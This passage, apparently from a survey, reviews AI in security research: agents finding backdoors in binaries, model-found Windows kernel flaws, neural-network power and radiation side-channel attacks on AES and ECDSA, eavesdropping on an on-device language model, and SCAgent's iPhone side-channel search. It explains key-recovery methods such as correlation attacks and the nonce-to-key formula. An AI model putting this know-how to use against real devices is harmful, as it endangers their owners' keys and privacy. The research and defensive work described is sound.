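The BinaryAudit benchmark tests whether AI agents can find backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker) in compiled programs. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, added backdoors to open-source network programs, compiled them, and asked agents for the address of the function that contained the backdoor. The backdoors were not very sophisticated, and the team believed that a skilled person could spot them fairly easily. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of them.

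In one success, Claude Opus 4.5 took five minutes to find a backdoor in a web server. It identified a library that could run system commands and traced this ability to a function called `li_check_debug_header`. The function's name had survived compilation, and the model flagged it as suspicious before reading the code. Without the name, the task would have been harder.

Opus 4.6 missed a backdoor that the team considered embarrassingly obvious. It found the right function in a program that assigns network addresses and identified that the function ran a system command. But it treated this as a legitimate feature and didn't check where the command came from, which was a message that anyone on the network could send.

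The models also made the opposite error, reporting a nonexistent backdoor or other problem in clean binaries 28% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro described in detail how one program would execute the text of a command-line option, naming a function and a memory position. The source code shows that the program reads that option as a number and never executes it. Grabowski and colleagues could refute the claim because they had the source code, but an analyst with only the binary would have to retrace the model's work to find the error.

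The scoring may also be too generous. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, in a thread mirrored on Brian Lovin's website, saw Claude wrongly report a backdoor in the same function in both of two runs on a clean version of a program. In the altered version, that function does contain the backdoor. Since the test seems to check only the backdoor's location, the model could pass by repeating its guess and inventing the rest of its answer. This is one user's observation of a single task, but the weakness is plausible.

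False alarms can be avoided. In a later ranking, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, GPT-5.2 Codex at its highest effort setting found 46% of the backdoors and raised no false alarms on the clean binaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49%, with a false alarm rate of 17%. The whole benchmark has only 33 tasks, so the true false alarm rate for GPT-5.2 Codex could still be a few percent.

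### Selected files and hard files

Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, published in 2025, describes an agent that reverse engineers a file without any information about its origin and judges whether it is malicious. The agent maps how the program's parts connect, examines the important functions with decompilers and other tools, and records the evidence for each claim. A separate tool checks the final report against that record. Microsoft tested the agent on two very different sets of files.

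| Measure | Windows drivers from public sources | Files awaiting expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Benign files wrongly flagged | 2% | 4% |

The drivers, programs that let Windows control hardware, were already labeled malicious or benign. The malicious ones came from a public database of drivers that attackers had used, and the benign ones came from Windows Update. The other set contained nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's automated tools could classify. These files were also newer than the training data for Ire's models, so that data could not have included information about them.

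Judging by the rounded figures, slightly more than half of the files in the hard set were malicious, around 2,200. Ire caught nearly 600 of these and missed over 1,600, while wrongly flagging about 70 benign files. This is a real gain for Microsoft, because its other tools had classified none of the files in the set. But the precision of 0.89 depends on the share of malicious files. If only 1% had been malicious, the same error rates would have produced a precision of about 6%.

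Since then Microsoft has published individual cases. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a malicious file that only a handful of about 70 security products detected on 4 June 2026. Names inside the file suggested that it intercepted network traffic. Ire flagged the names as suspicious but did not report any interception, because the relevant function only changed a Windows setting. Gemini lacked this restraint in BinaryAudit, though Microsoft chose the Ire example. Microsoft's project page, *Project Ire*, still quotes the driver results but omits the recall of 0.26. It says that Ire "will ship" in the company's Defender security software.

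### People working with AI

The evidence on whether AI helps people understand binaries is much thinner. In *REx86* (2025), undergraduates on a malware course examined a program, written for the study, that plants false evidence in a user's browsing history. The researchers compared a model specialised for reverse engineering with the general model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and asked students whether the answers had improved their understanding. This comparison can show which model students find more helpful, but not how much AI speeds up their work or whether professionals would benefit.

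A case involving real malware suggests that AI assistance can greatly speed up the work of less experienced analysts. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, AI models that examined a program called fast16 on their own at best mistook it for a rootkit, malware that hides deep in the operating system, as most human analysts had at first. With Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as assistants, a less experienced analyst could do in 8 to 10 hours what had taken an expert three weeks. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, because the expert had already worked out what fast16 did, and anyone who knew the answer could steer the models away from the rootkit theory.

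The most useful figure on experts is still the 92 points they scored in CREBench without AI. Good analysts were ahead of the models of early 2026, but the score doesn't measure how much they would gain from using one.

### Flaws in closed-source software

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that their two-step method had found vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems. An attacker could use some to crash servers remotely and others to take full control of smartphones through their firmware, and could chain several to take over a desktop computer. The researchers did not say how many programs they had searched or how many reports had been wrong. No vendor had yet released a fix, so they named no products and published fingerprints of two files, neither of which Anthropic had released by 17 July. The findings are plausible given Anthropic's results on open-source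 software, but outsiders have had almost nothing to check.

Kim and colleagues at the University of Illinois have since provided much better evidence that agents can find flaws in closed-source software. They tested seven models on 12 parts of the Windows kernel, as Microsoft shipped it in December 2025. The agents had Ghidra, Microsoft's published function names, a debugger and a machine they could crash, but no hints or internet access. Each agent worked on one target until it had written three million tokens (pieces of text).

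A finding counted only if the agent's test program crashed a fresh copy of Windows from an ordinary user's account. GPT-6 Sol then judged whether the agent's explanation fitted the crash and whether the flaw was a duplicate. The team also gave the model 30 real crashes with false explanations, and it rejected all 30. Human reviewers corrected 10 of its 334 verdicts in the main test.

| Model | Distinct flaws | Share of reports that were distinct flaws | Cost per flaw |
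|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | 84% | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 86% | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | 60% | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 79% | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 47% | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13 | 50% | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 57% | $23 |

In Galea Curmi and Wilde's comparison on source code, GLM 5.3 found more flaws per run than the other models listed, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On Windows binaries, it came second to last. The targets differed in other ways besides the missing source code, but the reversal is a reason for caution in using a model's skill with either source code or binaries to predict its skill with the other.

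Kim and colleagues could also estimate recall, the share of existing vulnerabilities that the models found, which is rarely possible on real software. Between January and September 2026, Microsoft's updates fixed 228 vulnerabilities present in the tested version. Together, the seven models had found 58 of them, or 25%. Only some of the misses happened because the models didn't look in the right place. For 77 of the 110 findings that still worked on the newer Windows, another model had read the faulty function without reporting a flaw in it.

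After further experiments with GPT-6 Sol, the team counted 146 distinct flaws that still crashed the September version of Windows. The team calls these zero-days, but the crashes prove only that Microsoft had not fixed the flaws, and it may already have known about them. The judge classed 82 as able only to crash the machine, 43 as possible information leaks and 21 as possible ways to take control. The test did not require working exploits, so it does not show how many of the flaws attackers could exploit despite Windows' mitigations.

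The dangerous flaws were also the least likely to be new. Of 64 findings in the main test that might let an attacker take control, only 10 still worked in September. In 48 of the other 54, Microsoft had fixed the flaw before the test, so someone else had probably found it first. Three-quarters of the findings were in three components that read disk images. To exploit these, an attacker would typically need the victim to open a malicious image or plug in a USB drive.

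The tools made a large difference. With a smaller budget, GPT-6 Sol found an average of 70 flaws across the 12 targets when it had the Ghidra decompiler and the function names. It found 44 without the names and 23 without the decompiler. Many other companies do not publish function names, so results on their software may be closer to the 44 found without names.

### Comparing a program before and after a patch

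Kim and colleagues compiled their list of 228 known flaws by comparing Windows before and after each security update. An update to a closed-source program changes many functions, most of them for reasons unrelated to security. The team used ordinary software to match the functions in the two versions and an AI model to pick out changes that looked like fixes. An agent then worked out what each fix had repaired, and the researchers reviewed every result by hand.

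Defenders can use such a comparison to judge how urgent an update is, check whether a fix is complete, or recognise attacks on machines that lack it. Attackers can use it to learn how an n-day works. Makers of closed-source software used to gain some time because machine code is laborious to read, but open-source projects such as Linux never had that delay. AI reduces this work for both sides, though it helps attackers more. Kim and colleagues needed an accurate list and had to check every entry, whereas an attacker needs only one correct guess and can test it on an unpatched copy of the program.

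## Reading secrets from power, radiation and timing measurements

A decompiler can show how a program uses a secret key, but it can't show the key itself if the key is stored in a chip that never releases it. The chip in a payment card, for example, accepts a message, encrypts or signs it, and returns only the result. An attacker may still get the key through a side channel, such as the time the chip takes or the power it uses.

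### How a correct calculation gives away its key

RSA, a widely used method for encryption and signatures, requires the chip to raise a number to a secret power. A common algorithm works through the secret exponent bit by bit. For each bit, it squares an intermediate result, and if the bit is 1, it also multiplies the result, which takes longer. Hou's university course *Cryptography and Embedded System Security* shows a power trace with ten such rounds. Anyone who can tell the long rounds from the short ones can read off the bits 1011101011, which is the secret exponent 747. One round is ambiguous, but an attacker can try both values.

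Programmers protect against timing attacks with constant-time code, which performs the same steps whatever the key is. But the chip's power use still depends on the data it handles. In many chips, for example, it rises with the number of 1s in a byte.

Nagpal's lecture *Power Analysis Attacks* (Graz University of Technology, 2024) explains how to use power measurements to recover a key from AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. An AES key usually has 16 bytes, which gives 2^128 possible keys, far too many to try. Early in the calculation, however, the chip combines each byte of the message with a single byte of the key and looks up the result in a public table. An attacker who knows the messages can guess one key byte, work out which value the chip would look up for each message, and predict how much power that would take. Each byte has 256 possible values, so guessing all 16 bytes separately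 takes at most 4,096 guesses.

The attacker then records a trace for each message and checks which guess gives predictions that correlate best with the measurements. The attacker doesn't need to know when the lookup happens, because they can test every point in the trace. But the same step has to appear at the same point in each trace.

### Detecting a leak and recovering a key

A test may show that measurements depend on a secret, that someone can recover the secret in a laboratory, or that someone can recover it from a device in use. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next.

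Testers usually detect a leak by comparing two groups of traces recorded with different data. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention of counting a leak as detectable if the t-statistic, a standard measure of the difference between the groups, exceeds 4.5 at any point. AISLE's work on the OpenSSL timing leak also went no further than detection.

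*CESBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of what language models know about cryptographic engineering, includes a case in which an attack detects a leak but does not recover the key. An evaluator who already knows the key attacks an unprotected AES device. After 20,000 traces, the correct guess has a correlation of 0.023 with the measurements and ranks fourth among the candidates. The leak is real and reproducible, but an attacker who did not know the key would have picked the wrong value.

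The textbook *Power Analysis Attacks*, by Stefan Mangard, Elisabeth Oswald and Thomas Popp, covers how to estimate the number of traces an attacker needs. If the correct guess has correlation r and wrong guesses have none, the estimate is

n = 3 + 8 (z / ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)))²

The value z sets the confidence level, with 3.72 corresponding to 99.99%. At that level, a correlation of 0.1 requires about 2,750 traces, and a correlation of 0.01 requires about 277,000. For the evaluator's correlation of 0.023, the formula gives about 52,000, which helps explain why 20,000 traces were too few.

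When r is small, the formula is close to 28/r². If noise already dominates the measurement, doubling the noise roughly halves r and so quadruples the number of traces needed. Moving the probe away can increase that number even more, because the strength of radiation falls roughly with the square of the distance. If the measured signal drops to a quarter and the noise stays the same, the attacker needs about 16 times as many traces.

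The device's designers can also limit how many traces an attacker can collect for each key. Nagpal describes a scheme in which a device uses each key for only two encryptions, one for the data and one to generate the next key. This prevents attacks that need thousands of traces of the same key.

### Training on a copy of the device

The formula is for an attacker who has only a general idea of how power depends on data. In a profiled attack, the attacker instead builds a model of the particular device. They obtain a copy of the target on which they know the key, record many traces from it, and train the model to recognise which value the chip was handling. They then record traces from the target. For each trace, the model gives a probability for every possible value, and the attacker combines these probabilities until one key is clearly the most likely. The attack may need few traces from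 the target because the model has already been trained on the copy.

The older way to do this is a template attack, which describes the typical signal and noise for each value at a few chosen points in the trace. Bursztein, Gruber and colleagues (2026) note in *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position* that it works best if the traces line up precisely and an expert has picked the right points.

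Neural networks need less of this preparation. A convolutional network applies the same small filters along the whole trace, so it can recognise a pattern that arrives slightly early or late. By 2017 researchers were using these networks against chips designed to vary their timing.

Networks can also overcome some forms of masking, a countermeasure in which the chip combines each secret value with a fresh random number (the mask) and calculates with the result. Neither the mask nor the masked value alone reveals the secret, so a simple correlation attack fails. But the trace contains signals from both, and a network can learn to combine them.

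Researchers have compared many of these networks on ASCAD, a public collection of traces released in 2018. It contains radiation measurements from an 8-bit microcontroller running masked AES. *Machine Learning-Based AES Key Recovery via Side-Channel Analysis on the ASCAD Dataset* (Poudel and Rahimi, 2025) reports recovering one key byte with about 65 traces. The test used the easier version of the collection, in which every trace uses the same key and covers only 700 points. The training and attack traces came from the same collection, so the result does not show that the network would work on a second device.

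### Google's attack on masked signatures

Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning*, wanted one network design that could attack different ciphers and countermeasures without an expert preparing the traces. Their system, GPAM, uses a transformer, the type of network used in language models, because it can relate distant parts of a trace, and some of their traces had more than 16 million points.

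Their main target was the NXP K82F, a microcontroller with a built-in cryptographic accelerator, which they used for the main calculation in ECDSA signatures. Each ECDSA signature needs a fresh secret number, the nonce. If an attacker learns the nonce of even one signature, they can calculate the private key:

private key = (v × nonce − hash) / u

Here u and v are the two public halves of the signature, the hash is a fingerprint of the signed message, and the arithmetic is modular. An attacker who knows only the first four bits of the nonce for about 80 signatures can also find the key, using a mathematical method called a lattice attack.

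The team trained GPAM on one chip and tested it on another of the same model. The table shows how often it correctly predicted the first byte of the nonce from a single trace. Guessing would succeed 0.4% of the time.

| Countermeasure | Masks known during training | Masks unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-time only | 100% | 100% |
| Additive masking | 78.8% | 0.3% |
| Multiplicative masking | 66.2% | 22.8% |
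| Both kinds of masking | 8.6% | Not reported |

With about 7,800 traces from the second chip, the team recovered the private key from all three masked versions. For the version with both kinds of masking, GPAM predicted the first four bits correctly only 72% of the time. At that accuracy, the chance that 80 randomly chosen predictions would all be right is about three in a trillion. The team therefore favoured predictions with fairly high confidence scores, and repeated the calculation with different selections until one yielded the key.

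Having the chip's random masks during training made a large difference to GPAM's results. A chip's designer can record them, but someone who buys the finished chip usually can't. Without the masks, GPAM did no better than guessing against additive masking, though it still recovered the key from the version with multiplicative masking. The nonces are easier to obtain for training, because an attacker who knows the private key of their own copy of the chip can rearrange the formula above and calculate the nonce of every signature it makes.

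GPAM's results also show that detecting leakage can fall far short of recovering the key. In a 2023 contest, entrants attacked two masked AES designs on programmable chips. GPAM detected leakage in both designs using as many traces as the best entries had used, 290,000 for one and 901,000 for the other. But it narrowed the search only to between about 2^70 and 2^90 keys, and the contest required fewer than 2^68.

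### From one board to another

Chips of the same model differ slightly, and so do the boards and probes around them. A neural network can learn these differences along with the signal. According to *Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026), a paper on eavesdropping through smartphone cameras, tests on the same device used for training can overstate accuracy by an order of magnitude.

One remedy is to train on several devices, so that the network learns what they have in common. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) credits the idea to X-DeepSCA, a system from 2019. In *s-MDM* (2026), Sayadi, van Dijk and Jin measured how much it helps. They recorded radiation from STM32F411 microcontrollers running unprotected AES, trained networks on one, two or three boards, and attacked another board of the same type. They then tried the same networks on the Piñata,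 a practice board with a different layout, whose power use they measured directly.

The last column gives the average rank of the correct key value across three training runs. A rank of 0 means the network ranked the correct value first. Random guessing would average 127.5.

| Training boards | Traces needed on an identical board | Rank on the Piñata |
|---|---|---|
| One | Not recovered | 17 to 36 |
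| Two | 586 | 1 to 235 |
| Three | 109 | 146 to 244 |
| Two, plus simulated boards | Not recovered | 0.4 to 3.3 |

Training on three boards instead of two cut the number of traces needed to attack an identical board by four-fifths, but made the result on the Piñata worse than guessing. The Piñata's signal was much stronger than the other boards', so the networks failed because the signal looked different, not because it was faint. Training on simulated boards with more varied signals fixed this, but real boards worked better when the target was an identical board.

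Even these tests gave the attacker some help. Sayadi and colleagues cut each board's traces to a short window around the moment of strongest leakage. An evaluator would normally find that moment on the target by using the key, which a real attacker doesn't have.

Measuring radiation adds another source of error, because the signal changes with the probe's position. Bursztein, Gruber and colleagues tested this with two laboratories, in Munich and Zurich, whose staff never visited each other. Both measured STM32F303 microcontrollers running unprotected AES, with the probe less than 0.2 mm from the chip in the closer measurements. The Zurich team positioned its probe by eye, using a photograph. One laboratory at first unknowingly used a different version of the chip, and the researchers confirmed that the two versions were not equivalent. An attacker trying to buy a matching device could easily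 make the same mistake.

A network trained on many probe positions in one laboratory detected leakage across a fairly wide area of the other laboratory's chip. A network trained only at the best position, with about five times as many traces, detected significant leakage at just one point there, so variety in the training data helped more than quantity. The team measured only whether the correct value of one key byte ranked better than chance, so the experiment shows that detection carries over between laboratories but does not show key recovery.

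They did recover a full key in a harder experiment on the STM32F415, which has a dedicated AES circuit. They trained on one chip with about 11.5 million traces and attacked a second chip in a different room. The network's signal was too weak to use directly, so they fed its output into an ordinary correlation attack. A first attempt with 128,000 traces per probe position failed. With more traces, they recovered the key at only a few of the 121 positions, each of which took about 660,000 traces. By the textbook formula, that many traces corresponds to a correlation of about 0.0065. The same team used the same probe in both set-ups, so the set-ups differed less than an attacker's equipment might.

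### A language model's words as the secret

Attackers can use the same methods to steal other secrets. People sometimes run language models on their own devices to keep health questions and other private matters away from cloud services. In October 2026, Alhalawani and colleagues measured radiation from a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer, while it ran the language model LLaMA 3.2 1B. They asked the model to say "hello" followed by one of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "depression", and recorded 120,750 traces.

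The network identified the word from a single trace 97.2% of the time. It had already been trained on ordinary photographs, and it received each trace as an image of the trace's frequencies over time. Networks that received the raw trace scored 5% to 7%, against 2% for guessing. GPAM had worked well on raw traces of similar length, so the best form of input probably depends on the target and the network.

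The attack was much less precise on words it had not trained on. The network ranked the correct word or word fragment among its top 100 guesses out of 128,256 in 67% of cases, but never among its top five. Still, the classifier for the 50 known words often responded confidently to unfamiliar medical terms, so an eavesdropper could infer even from a wrong guess that the conversation was about health.

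The 97.2% result came from very favourable conditions. The sensitive word was always in the same position, the processor ran at a fixed speed, and a signal from the computer marked the start of the relevant calculation. The training and test traces came from the same collection, and the researchers reported no test on a second Raspberry Pi. Sayadi and colleagues' failure with one training board suggests that a change of device could matter a great deal.

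### Who can use these attacks

For side channels, the hardest of the five links is usually the second, whether the tested target resembles one that matters. Attackers can sometimes measure timing over a network without touching the device, but all the power and radiation attacks described above require physical access. The researchers placed a probe on or very near the circuit board, which on many products would mean opening the case. They also used development boards that were easy to buy and program. Buyers of a locked commercial device may be unable to choose the key or run test software, so even an identical copy can be hard to train on.

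Attackers also have to find the start of the calculation. Google's signature attack, the experiment in Munich and Zurich, and the Raspberry Pi attack all used a trigger signal for this. Alhalawani and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead search the measurements for the repeating pattern that the language model produces. This is plausible, since the pattern is visible on an oscilloscope, but they did not test how much it would reduce accuracy.

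Manufacturers and certification laboratories face few of these obstacles. They can have the device, its design and its keys, and they want to find leaks before the product goes on sale. Zhou and colleagues list several certification schemes for such products, two of which, SESIP and PSA Certified, directly cover resistance to side-channel attacks. Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues designed GPAM so that engineers without specialist training could test a countermeasure during development. They estimated that tuning it for a new target would cost less than $2,500 in rented computing. Training with known masks is a sensible way for a chip designer to look for the worst case, but it doesn't measure what an outsider could do.

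Researchers have also recovered keys from commercial security chips that lacked masking, so development boards are not the only devices at risk. None of the studies described here reports a criminal or an intelligence service using a neural network on power or radiation traces. That is only weak evidence that nobody does, because a passive probe leaves nothing in the device's logs and the victim may never learn how the key was stolen.

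## AI agents that search for side channels

In the attacks on power and radiation traces, a person had already decided which secret to steal, where to place the probe and which calculation to record, so the neural network only had to analyze the traces. An agent that searches for side channels has to choose a secret worth learning, propose a signal that might depend on it, and work out whether an attacker could measure that signal with ordinary permissions.

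Language models suit this work because they can read the documentation of a whole operating system and suggest which of its functions might leak information. They also suggest functions that don't exist and measurements that no attacker could make, so each idea needs checking.

### Spying on an iPhone from an ordinary app

The most complete attempt so far is SCAgent, which searches for side channels in iOS, the iPhone's operating system. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes the victim has installed a harmless-looking app, such as an audio player, that runs in the background. The app can't look inside other apps, but it can read some information about the whole phone, such as the amount of free storage. Other apps change that amount as they save temporary files, and the pattern of changes can reveal which app is open.

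SCAgent starts by looking for activities that people might want to keep private. An AI agent explores popular apps, and a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judges whether each action would reveal something personal. The agent generated 1,433 actions, from which the researchers chose 18 to test, including turning on pregnancy tracking in the health app Flo. The agent used the Android versions of the apps because mature app-exploring agents exist mainly for Android. The researchers matched the activities to the iPhone versions and made all their measurements on iPhones.

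Gemini reads system documentation and proposes ten signals at a time. In a separate step, Gemini checks each proposal against the documentation to determine whether a background app without special permissions could measure it. SCAgent then records a few traces and keeps the signal only if it identifies the activity at least twice as often as guessing would. It feeds a summary of the failures into the next round of proposals, and stops when fewer than a fifth of a batch pass.

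Of 80 proposals, 39 passed, 30 revealed too little, and one was a duplicate. The other ten were impossible for the assumed attacker, because seven wouldn't work in the background and three broke the rules that isolate apps from each other. The instructions had spelled out these limits. At the reported price of 22 cents per batch, the language model cost less than $2 for all 80 proposals.

Earlier studies of iOS had not reported any of the 39 signals, but the threshold for accepting them was low. With 100 possible apps, guessing is right 1% of the time, so a signal could pass with 2% accuracy. The six signals that Xu and colleagues describe in detail are far more accurate. The table shows how often each one, used alone, identified the right app or website out of 100.

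| Signal | Apps | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Free storage | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Delay of a small task on the graphics processor | 82.4% | 81.6% |
| Delay of a small task on the AI processor | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Irregularities in the spying app's own timing | 81.7% | Not used |
| Delay in reading from fast memory | Not used | 72.5% |
| Delay in writing to storage | Not used | 67.0% |

The spying app reads the amount of free storage directly. For the other signals, it times small operations, which take longer when another app is using the same hardware.

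Finally, SCAgent combines several signals and feeds them to TabPFN, a general-purpose classifier that can work from a few labelled examples. With 40 training recordings of each app or website, it picked the correct app out of 100 in 98.1% of tests and the correct website out of 100 in 96.7%. The best earlier attack had scored 94.1% and 93.7%.

The new signals account for only part of that improvement. Using only signals known from earlier studies, the same classifier reached 97.8% on apps and 93.6% on websites, so the new ones added 0.3 percentage points for apps and 3.1 for websites. They would matter more if Apple blocked the known signals, because the classifier still reached 95.0% on apps and 90.1% on websites with the new ones alone.

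The system also distinguished six activities within Flo, the travel app Trip and the video app TikTok, with 97% to 99% accuracy. These percentages are consistent with only 60 or 70 test recordings per app, and the attacker would first have to know which app was open.

### Obstacles on a real phone

The large tests used an iPhone 14 with iOS 16.3, an old version on which the researchers could remove Apple's restrictions and automate the recording. The attack itself doesn't require removing them. On the much newer iOS 26.4.2, SCAgent identified websites with 96.5% accuracy in 1,200 tests. For apps, the researchers had to record by hand, so they had only four training recordings and one test recording per app. SCAgent identified 82 of the 100 apps correctly. The lower score may be due more to the shortage of training data than to any improvement in iOS.

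Xu and colleagues trained one classifier on recordings from an iPhone 13 and an iPhone 14, and it identified websites with about 95% accuracy on both. Because both phones were in the training data, the test doesn't show how well the attack works on other phone models. In the radiation experiments on microcontrollers, a network trained on one board failed even on another board of the same type.

Apple's review of new apps may not stop such an attack. The researchers submitted a monitoring app disguised as an audio player, and it passed. They never released it. They reported the signals to Apple in January 2026. Their paper, published in May, mentions no fix and says Apple's security team was still examining the reports.

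The team tested simple defences, with mixed results. Limiting how often iOS refreshes the values barely affected the accuracy of identifying apps, which stayed above 98%. Adding random noise to them cut the accuracy for websites to about 30%, but it would also disrupt legitimate apps that need precise readings.

### When most visits go to other websites

In the website test, every recording came from one of 100 known sites. Real users also visit sites that the attacker never trained on, which the attack must classify as unknown. Xu and colleagues do not report how often it would mistake such a site for one of the 100.

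Suppose 1% of a person's visits go to watched sites, and the attack detects 96.7% of those visits and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. The false alarm rate and the use of 96.7% as a detection rate are both assumptions. Out of 10,000 visits, the 100 to watched sites produce about 97 correct alerts. The other 9,900 produce 99 false alarms, so only about half of the alerts are correct.

In general, if a share b of visits goes to watched sites, the detection rate is d and the false alarm rate is f, the share of alerts that are right is

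b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

| Visits to watched sites | False alarm rate | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

An attacker watching for one rarely visited site would face the situation in the last row. Repeated alerts about the same site would be stronger evidence, unless another site the person often visits produces a similar pattern. The problem is probably smaller for apps, because a phone has a limited number installed and the attacker could train on most of the popular ones.

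### The timing leak in OpenSSL

The timing leak that AISLE's system found in OpenSSL, CVE-2025-9231, involved fewer unknowns because the source code was public and the secret was the private key for SM2, a Chinese standard for digital signatures. A sanitizer can't detect a timing leak as it can the memory flaws that AISLE later found in the same library, so confirming the leak requires measurements.

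OpenSSL's developers fixed this zero-day, but nobody is known to have used it to recover a key. An attacker would need to find a system that signs with SM2 on a 64-bit ARM processor, measure how long each signature takes for enough signatures to overcome the noise, and work out the key from the timing differences.

### Agents in the laboratory and in chip design

For power and radiation attacks, agents have mostly automated work that experts already know how to do. An early example is AgentSCA, from a 2023 master's thesis (Yaman, *AgentSCA*). *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in security, describes it as an agent that refines its work step by step until it has a complete attack. The thesis includes such a loop in its design, but in the experiments the system depended heavily on an expert.

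In those experiments, the expert told the model which step of AES to attack and how to predict its power use. The model still wrote code for the wrong step at first, but succeeded after the expert gave it a correct program to imitate. A later version, trained with human feedback, produced code that recovered an AES key from fewer than 2,000 traces. When Yaman tried to extract the secret weights of a neural network from a Google AI chip, the analysis gave the wrong values. The thesis also reports a 100% success rate for the final version, but on a quiz of ten questions.

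Later systems did more of the practical work. In Waligóra's *Large Language Models in side-channel cryptanalysis* (2025), GPT-4 wrote and ran power and timing attacks on physical hardware, collecting and analysing the measurements with some human help. Annamalai and Kulkarni (2026) used an agent to run power measurements of an AES circuit on a laboratory board. The circuit spreads the whole cipher over 161,000 logic gates, whose activity creates a lot of noise. In both cases the researchers had chosen the secret and had the device in front of them.

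Certification laboratories could use such agents to plan tests, even if the agents discover nothing. *SCA-GPT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that testers following ISO/IEC 17825, a standard for side-channel testing, have to work out a new procedure for each device and type of algorithm. The paper's agent is meant to automate that planning.

Chip designers can look for leaks even earlier, before there is a device to measure. They normally have to simulate a chip's power use in great detail. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) describes a system called NetlistWhisperer, in which several language models instead read a design's list of gates and wires and predict which wires will leak. The models vote to reduce errors, and the system then generates a masked version of the design. Leaky wires are rare, so false alarms cause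 the same difficulty as in the website example. Knechtel and colleagues call the predictions accurate but give no error rate, and only simulation or measurement can show that the masked design is safe.

The skills that help AI agents find side channels can also help someone sabotage a chip. Knechtel and colleagues describe a competition in which people with little hardware experience used AI agents to insert malicious circuits, some of which leaked secrets through side channels. An attacker would still need access to the chip's design before manufacture.

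### Knowing the answer and knowing why

An agent that proposes side channels needs to understand why a signal would leak. CESBench, a cryptographic engineering test by Zhou and colleagues, separates that understanding from recall. The team tested 11 models on its 380 expert-written questions, which cover subjects including side channels, countermeasures and certification.

| Type of task | Best model's score |
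|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 98.6% |
| Writing code | 95.1% |
| Diagnosing an engineering problem | 88.4% |
| Judging a claim and justifying the verdict | 58.8% |

One claim the models had to judge is that erasing a key from memory immediately after use is enough to stop an attacker who cuts the power and reads the memory chips. The claim is false, partly because the attacker can still read the key while it is in use, and cooling the chips preserves their contents for longer. Across all models, 88.5% of the true-or-false verdicts were correct, but the justifications for those correct verdicts earned only 53.4% of the marks. Some answers may have lost marks because they were short and left out a point the graders wanted. Even so, a device maker who asks a model whether a countermeasure works should give little weight to a "yes" that comes without an explanation.

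Models do better when a program can test their ideas. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could break encryption and related algorithms mathematically, without physical measurements. An attack counted only if it worked again with fresh secrets. Each model broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 algorithms with known practical attacks. Each also broke the full-strength versions of between 6 and 12 of the 142 algorithms with no known practical attack.

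Some of these attacks were new. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 independently found a way to recover the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an encryption scheme submitted to a US standards competition, and Mythos 5 found an error in the published security proof of another scheme, KINDI. Neither scheme became a standard. The models also broke many versions of other algorithms that had been deliberately weakened. But Fluri and colleagues had used a language model to weaken most of these, which sometimes introduced unintended flaws.

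An agent can test a mathematical idea as fast as a computer can run the test. In a side-channel attack, a program can check a stolen key just as easily, but each attempt may require thousands of new measurements from a physical device.

### Has AI found a new Spectre?

Spectre, disclosed in 2018, is a family of side channels in processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and starts running them. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the instructions may have already moved data into the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker who causes a wrong prediction can then time memory accesses to work out a secret.

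In mid-2026 the chip technology company Arteris wrote in *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* that neither Mythos Preview nor OpenAI's restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber had found a flaw of this kind, and that the models had reported no flaws in the firmware that starts a computer. Arteris sells tools for checking chip security, so it has an interest in warning that AI will find hardware flaws next, but no obvious reason to play down what AI had already found.

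The statement about firmware is now out of date. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had found an 18-year-old critical flaw in EDK II, the open-source code behind most server firmware. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's AI found the same flaw independently. But the flaw was a memory error in software that runs before the operating system, not a flaw in the processor.

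New processor flaws did appear in the second half of 2026, and the credited finders were human research teams:

- In August, two MIT researchers got around Spectre defences in Intel and AMD processors and read a Linux password file in 18 minutes, according to Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*.
- Also in August, researchers from the CISPA institute in Germany and KU Leuven in Belgium showed that commercial RISC-V processors, which use an open instruction set, were vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reported that they read kernel memory from one chip at 338 bytes per second.
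- In September, the research group VUSec disclosed an attack called Branch Target Reuse, which Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, describes as a new form of Spectre.

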